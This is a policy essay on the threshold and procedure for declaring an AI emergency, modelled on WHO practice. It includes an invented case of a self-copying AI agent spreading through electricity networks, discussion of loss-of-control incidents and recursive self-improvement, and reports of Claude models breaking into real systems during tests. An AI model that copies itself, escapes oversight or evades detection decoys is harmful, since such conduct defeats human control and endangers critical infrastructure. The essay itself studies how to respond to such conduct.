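National governments have some powers, but in the United States only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). When US Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI was a national emergency, his speech had no legal effect. His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. He plans to reintroduce it in January.

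China has gone further in its written plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and infers that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The listing is modest evidence of this, since the same list includes data security.

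The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, counts three jurisdictions that require developers to report incidents: California, New York and the European Union. It adds that "reporting is not response", and that the United States has no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's law and the EU's code of practice both refer to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

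The reporting deadlines suit accident investigations better than emergency warnings. Under the EU's code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most reports, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a program's copies doubled every day, there would be 32 times as many after five days. These duties also mostly cover things that have already gone wrong, while a worrying test result may come before any incident.

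Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and is kept away from bad actors. The second aim could provide the information needed to raise an international alarm. But the published outline does not say who would receive the reports or decide that one of them called for joint action.

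### What the proposals would add

In September 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges governments to prepare for emergencies, require evidence that advanced systems are safe, and fund research into independent ways of checking that evidence. Its first recommendation, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, is that states agree on technical and institutional measures however soon advanced AI arrives. The scientists wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together and get countries to adopt basic precautions, including "tripwires", or warning signs agreed in advance. This would do much of the preparation for declaring an emergency, but it leaves open who would declare one.

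*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes WHO's Emergency Committee as its model for joint emergency action, although that committee can only give advice. The paper's examples of such action are suspending risky experiments, halting the use of models and freezing financial flows.

The difference matters because a more drastic declaration is harder to justify. In the earlier illustration, a declaration that cost 5 had a threshold of 14%. If declaring automatically halted a widely used model and so cost 30, the threshold would rise to 36%. The halt would have to raise the loss averted from 100 to about 283 to bring the threshold back to 14%. Keeping the declaration separate from the power to halt a model is therefore better, because an official can then warn people even when the probability is too low to justify a shutdown.

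Other proposals concern how reports of an incident would reach the person who declares an emergency. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) draws on the four-question chart that governments use to report outbreaks to WHO, and on the 1986 convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* calls for alert criteria that apply even when people have only credible grounds to suspect that AI is the cause. That would avoid a long argument about causes while the harm grew.

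A new treaty may not be necessary. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests preparing crisis procedures inside existing organisations, which could use them without waiting for governments to agree. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could handle market shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. This is probably the quickest way to get something working. But an incident may affect banks, hospitals and power companies at once, and the organisations responsible for responding might each wait for another to lead.

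An alarm is also useful only if people can act on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI, have arranged for agencies to work together, and have practised with AI scenarios since 2024. Rehearsal helped Uganda respond when Ebola crossed its border in 2019.

### Six things a declaration should contain

The health cases suggest a procedure that an AI authority could follow even if its legal powers were weak.

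1. Name the event by what people have observed, and leave the suspected cause out of the name. WHO did this with the birth defects in Brazil.
2. State what is unknown, including whether the apparent increase is real.
3. List the measures worth taking even if the suspicion is wrong, and check that none would do serious harm under another plausible cause.
4. Say what a declaration would add to the work already under way. The 2019 Ebola committee considered this, but published no estimate of the benefits or the harms.
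5. Fix a date for reviewing the decision, soon enough to match the speed of the threat.
6. Publish what evidence would raise, lower or end the alert. The MERS committee never did.

The parts are in this order because an official who has written the first three will often find that most of the useful measures can start immediately, which leaves a narrower question about the declaration.

### An invented case: break-ins at electricity companies

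Suppose electricity companies in four countries find intruders on their networks in the same week. The methods are similar, nobody has demanded money, and the power is still on. Investigators suspect an AI agent is copying itself from server to server with nobody directing it. But a criminal group could be using an AI model as a tool, or several groups could have bought the same ordinary hacking program.

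The declaration should call this "a cluster of similar break-ins at electricity companies". It should say that nobody knows whether the break-ins are connected, whether a person is directing them, or how many other companies have intruders they haven't noticed. The number of known break-ins will rise once companies start looking, as the number of reported microcephaly cases did in Brazil, so a rise would not by itself show that the intruders were spreading.

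The next step is to compare the possible measures under each explanation.

| Measure | Self-copying agent | Criminals using a model | Ordinary hacking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share technical signs of the break-ins with other companies | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Have the developer search its records | Helps if the agent runs on the developer's computers | Helps find the accounts | Helps clear the model |
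| Close unneeded remote access | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Install security fixes after a quick test | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Withdraw the suspected model from all customers | Helps only if the agent depends on the developer's computers | Stops the criminals until they switch models | Does harm if defenders are using the model |

The first four measures are worth taking whatever the cause. The quick test matters because rushed fixes can cause new failures, as apparently happened at the NSA in November. But withdrawing the model could make things worse if the suspicion is wrong, because security staff may be relying on it to find the intruders. Putting more larvicide in drinking water carries a similar risk.

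A declaration would add little if everyone was already cooperating, but it would help if companies in other countries were not looking for the same signs or if the developer had refused to search its records.

#### From 5% to 24%

Before examining the details, investigators think there is a 5% probability that a self-copying agent caused the cluster. Then they discover that the intruders worked for six days without a break and adapted to each new network within minutes. They estimate that this behavior would appear in 60% of clusters caused by such an agent and in 10% of other clusters, so it is six times as likely if an agent is responsible.

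Of 1,000 clusters, 50 would involve an agent, and 30 of those would show this behaviour. Of the other 950, 95 would also show it. An agent would therefore be involved in 30 of the 125 clusters that show the behaviour. Seeing the behaviour raises the probability of an agent from 5% to 24%, so an agent is still probably not involved.

Whether to declare at 24% depends on the alternative. These results use the earlier illustrative costs and assume that decisive evidence will arrive in three days:

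| Alternative to declaring now | Threshold | Expected gain from declaring now | Expected gain from the alternative | Better choice at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declare | 14% | 11.4 | 0 | Declare |
| Wait, keeping 20% of the benefit | 16% | 11.4 | 3.6 | Declare |
| Wait, keeping 80% of the benefit | 43% | 11.4 | 18 | Wait |

The evidence is the same in every row. At 24%, declaring now is better if waiting would destroy more than about 48% of the benefit. The investigators therefore need to find out how quickly the situation could worsen, which may be easier than finding out who or what is causing it.

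How much a three-day delay matters depends largely on where the agent is running. If it relies on the developer's computers, the developer can cut it off three days from now almost as well as today. If it is running its own copies on other people's servers and doubling their number daily, responders who wait three days will face eight times as many. An epidemic that doubles every three weeks grows by only about 10% in that time.

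#### How fragile the 24% is

The starting probability of 5% is the least well-supported number in the calculation, because nobody has a record of past clusters from which to estimate it. With a starting probability of 2%, the same evidence gives 11%, which is below all three thresholds. With 10%, it gives 40%, which leads to the same decisions as 24%.

The strength of the evidence is also uncertain. If the behaviour is only three times as likely with an agent as without one, the probability is 14%, right at the lowest threshold. To justify declaring at once when delay does little harm, the evidence would have to be more than 14 times as likely if the danger is real. Two officials could therefore disagree because one thinks human hackers often work in shifts around the clock and the other thinks they rarely do, and they can look into which of them is right.

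#### Choosing the review date and the triggers

The table idealises the evidence by treating it as decisive. Suppose instead that investigators can set up a decoy network and watch how the intruders behave. After three days, this test would detect 80% of agents, but would wrongly point to an agent in 10% of cases without one. A positive result would raise the probability of an agent from 24% to 72%, and a negative one would lower it to about 7%.

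If 80% of the benefit remains after the delay, waiting for this imperfect test has an expected gain of 13.3, still slightly better than declaring now. If only 20% remains, the expected gain is 1.7, and waiting is a serious mistake. An authority that waits should set its review for the day the results are due, rather than use WHO's three-month interval, which would be far too long.

The authority could announce in advance that it will raise the alert if the test is positive or if the break-ins continue after the developer cuts off the suspected accounts. It could lower the alert if the test is negative, and end it if investigators trace the break-ins to an ordinary program and a repeat search finds no others. It should keep the decoy's design secret, since an agent or a criminal that knew about it could avoid the decoy.

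### How AI differs from disease

#### Developers hold the evidence

When a government hides an outbreak, doctors, relatives and neighbouring countries may still notice sick people. But usually only an AI developer can see its records of what its models have done, so a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. This is a reason to raise an alarm earlier, particularly if the alarm would oblige the developer to share those records.

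But a developer that expects each disclosure to trigger a public emergency will look less hard for problems, or report fewer of them. WHO has the same difficulty with governments that fear travel bans. An authority could reduce this problem by being more lenient with developers that report promptly than with those whose problems others find first.

#### Developers can withdraw some models and cannot recall others

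A developer can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own computers, which nobody can do with a virus, so an authority can often wait for better evidence before declaring an emergency. If thieves or the public might copy the model, the authority must declare the emergency before they copy it, which may mean acting on test results alone.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack. This matters for the threshold for declaring an emergency, because a declaration made after control is permanently lost may avert very little, however certain the danger is. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani,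 Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends better protection of model weights, since responders can do much more while a model remains in one place.

#### Harm could spread within hours

Software can spread around the world in seconds, which is a reason to raise the alarm much earlier. Waiting two days for a committee would have done little harm in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, but in a fast-moving AI incident the worst damage might happen before the committee met.

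One official should therefore be able to issue a provisional alert alone. It would last perhaps 72 hours, and the committee should meet before it expires. The alert should include only measures that experts have already checked, such as sharing technical signs of an attack. This would produce more false alarms than WHO's process, but each would do less harm. A provisional alert would not suit every AI danger. If there are signs that an unreleased model could help a novice make a weapon, officials do not need to decide within hours.

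#### Governments compete over AI

Few governments gain from another country's epidemic, but many would gain if a rival stopped developing AI. They have a motive to exaggerate the danger of a rival's models and to play down the danger of their own. A government that suspects this will ignore the declaration, so declaring an emergency will avert less harm and is justified only if the danger is more likely to be real.

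This applies most to a joint halt, where a country that stops loses ground if others carry on. Checking compliance would also be hard. The Future Society points out that no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Competition hinders sharing a warning about break-ins much less, because each country can protect its own networks without trusting anyone else. An authority could therefore issue warnings early and demand stronger evidence before asking for a halt.

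#### Publicity can help attackers

A public warning about a software flaw makes the flaw more dangerous by showing attackers where to look, whereas a WHO press conference doesn't make a virus more dangerous. Many people feared this would happen when news of the PHP flaws leaked. This is a reason to give an early private warning to those who can fix the problem and warn the public later.

A case from December 2026 shows how hard this is to do well. On 2 December three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to newer encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers. It did not name the companies or the affected methods (Sabin, 2026,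 *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

The precaution looks sensible because the move was already under way. An executive order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. But two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. Outside cryptographers judged that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

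Because the discoveries were secret, operators couldn't tell whether to hurry to the newer kind of encryption. They should hurry if the discoveries concerned the older kind, but hurrying could be a mistake if they concerned the newer one. The NSA left the newer standards unchanged in its guidance, which suggests that it still trusted them, though outsiders can't check why. Its advice to build systems in which operators can easily swap one encryption method for another is sound in either case.

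Anthropic had shown its results to the government and the outside cryptographers before publishing them. An AI emergency committee could similarly show the dangerous details to a few independent experts, who would publish their judgement of how serious the danger is. The public would still have to trust those experts, so the committee should publish their names and interests, as WHO learned to do after 2009.

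### Three views on when to act

#### Acting before there is proof

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate the fears about AI might be misplaced, but that "I would rather be safe than sorry". Taken alone, this is the worst-case rule, which would justify almost any alarm. Sanders also suggested that November's outages might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns, although the companies had given separate, ordinary explanations for them.

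Sanders made a better argument by comparing AI with other products. When a toy or a restaurant's food hurts people, regulators investigate or close the business, yet companies may sell AI without basic safeguards even though some experts warn that it could kill everyone. The comparison supports permanent safety rules more than an emergency declaration, because an emergency needs an event that can end, and Sanders was describing the development of a whole technology.

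The case for acting early is strongest where waiting may make the evidence worse. AI companies increasingly use AI to do their research, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that this could make AI advance too fast for people to measure what models can do and test safeguards, though the institute says progress might also slow down. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has separately told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

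*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It was written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. If testers are about to lose the ability to measure the danger, a committee that waits for better measurements may never get them. But an immediate limit would be expensive and would need rival countries to cooperate. A cheaper first step is to agree now on triggers, such as the share of research that a company's AI systems complete without human help, and on what happens when a company reaches them.

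#### Waiting for demonstrated harm

The opposite view is that governments should wait until an AI system has done serious damage. Its supporters can argue that test results can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is, that the feared abuse of GPT-2 did not appear, and that restrictions take useful tools away from doctors and engineers. Responders also learn what to fix from real harm. Waiting is a good policy for dangers that start small and grow slowly, and it resembles what the MERS committee did.

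Waiting for demonstrated harm before declaring an emergency works badly if the first clear proof is itself a catastrophe, or if the damage can't be undone. Even then, supporters of this approach need not wait for deaths. Claude models have already broken into real systems during tests that went wrong, which demonstrated a dangerous ability without causing a disaster. An authority could count such near misses as demonstrated harm, and supporters would then disagree much less with people who want early triggers.

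The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, takes a position between the two. It argues that because the dangerous scenarios are so uncertain, governments should concentrate on keeping policymakers informed and responding quickly (CNAS, 2025). Faster response does make waiting safer, since less of the benefit is lost to the delay. But governments have to build that ability before they need it, and they may put this off for the same reason they put off declaring an emergency.

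#### Reforming institutions and building resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. They want a wide range of defences and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb damage and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think safety can depend mainly on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

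They take early warnings and the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously, and they plan frequent tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. They think AI is improving much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones, so a warning based only on the checkable tasks could come too early. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research suggests the gap between the two kinds of task may not give people much time.

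Their position also has a practical advantage because resilience helps whether or not anyone recognises the emergency. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Declaring an emergency over each one would exhaust everyone's attention, so companies and governments would have to handle most of them as routine.

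Resilience also affects when an alarm is worthwhile. Suppose the electricity companies in the invented case could run their equipment by hand for a week, and this halved the loss that a declaration would avert. The threshold for declaring an emergency would rise from 14% to 25%, just above the investigators' estimate of 24%, so they could wait for the results from the decoy network. But if the companies had only planned to train their staff to do this, the investigators would still have to use the 14% threshold.
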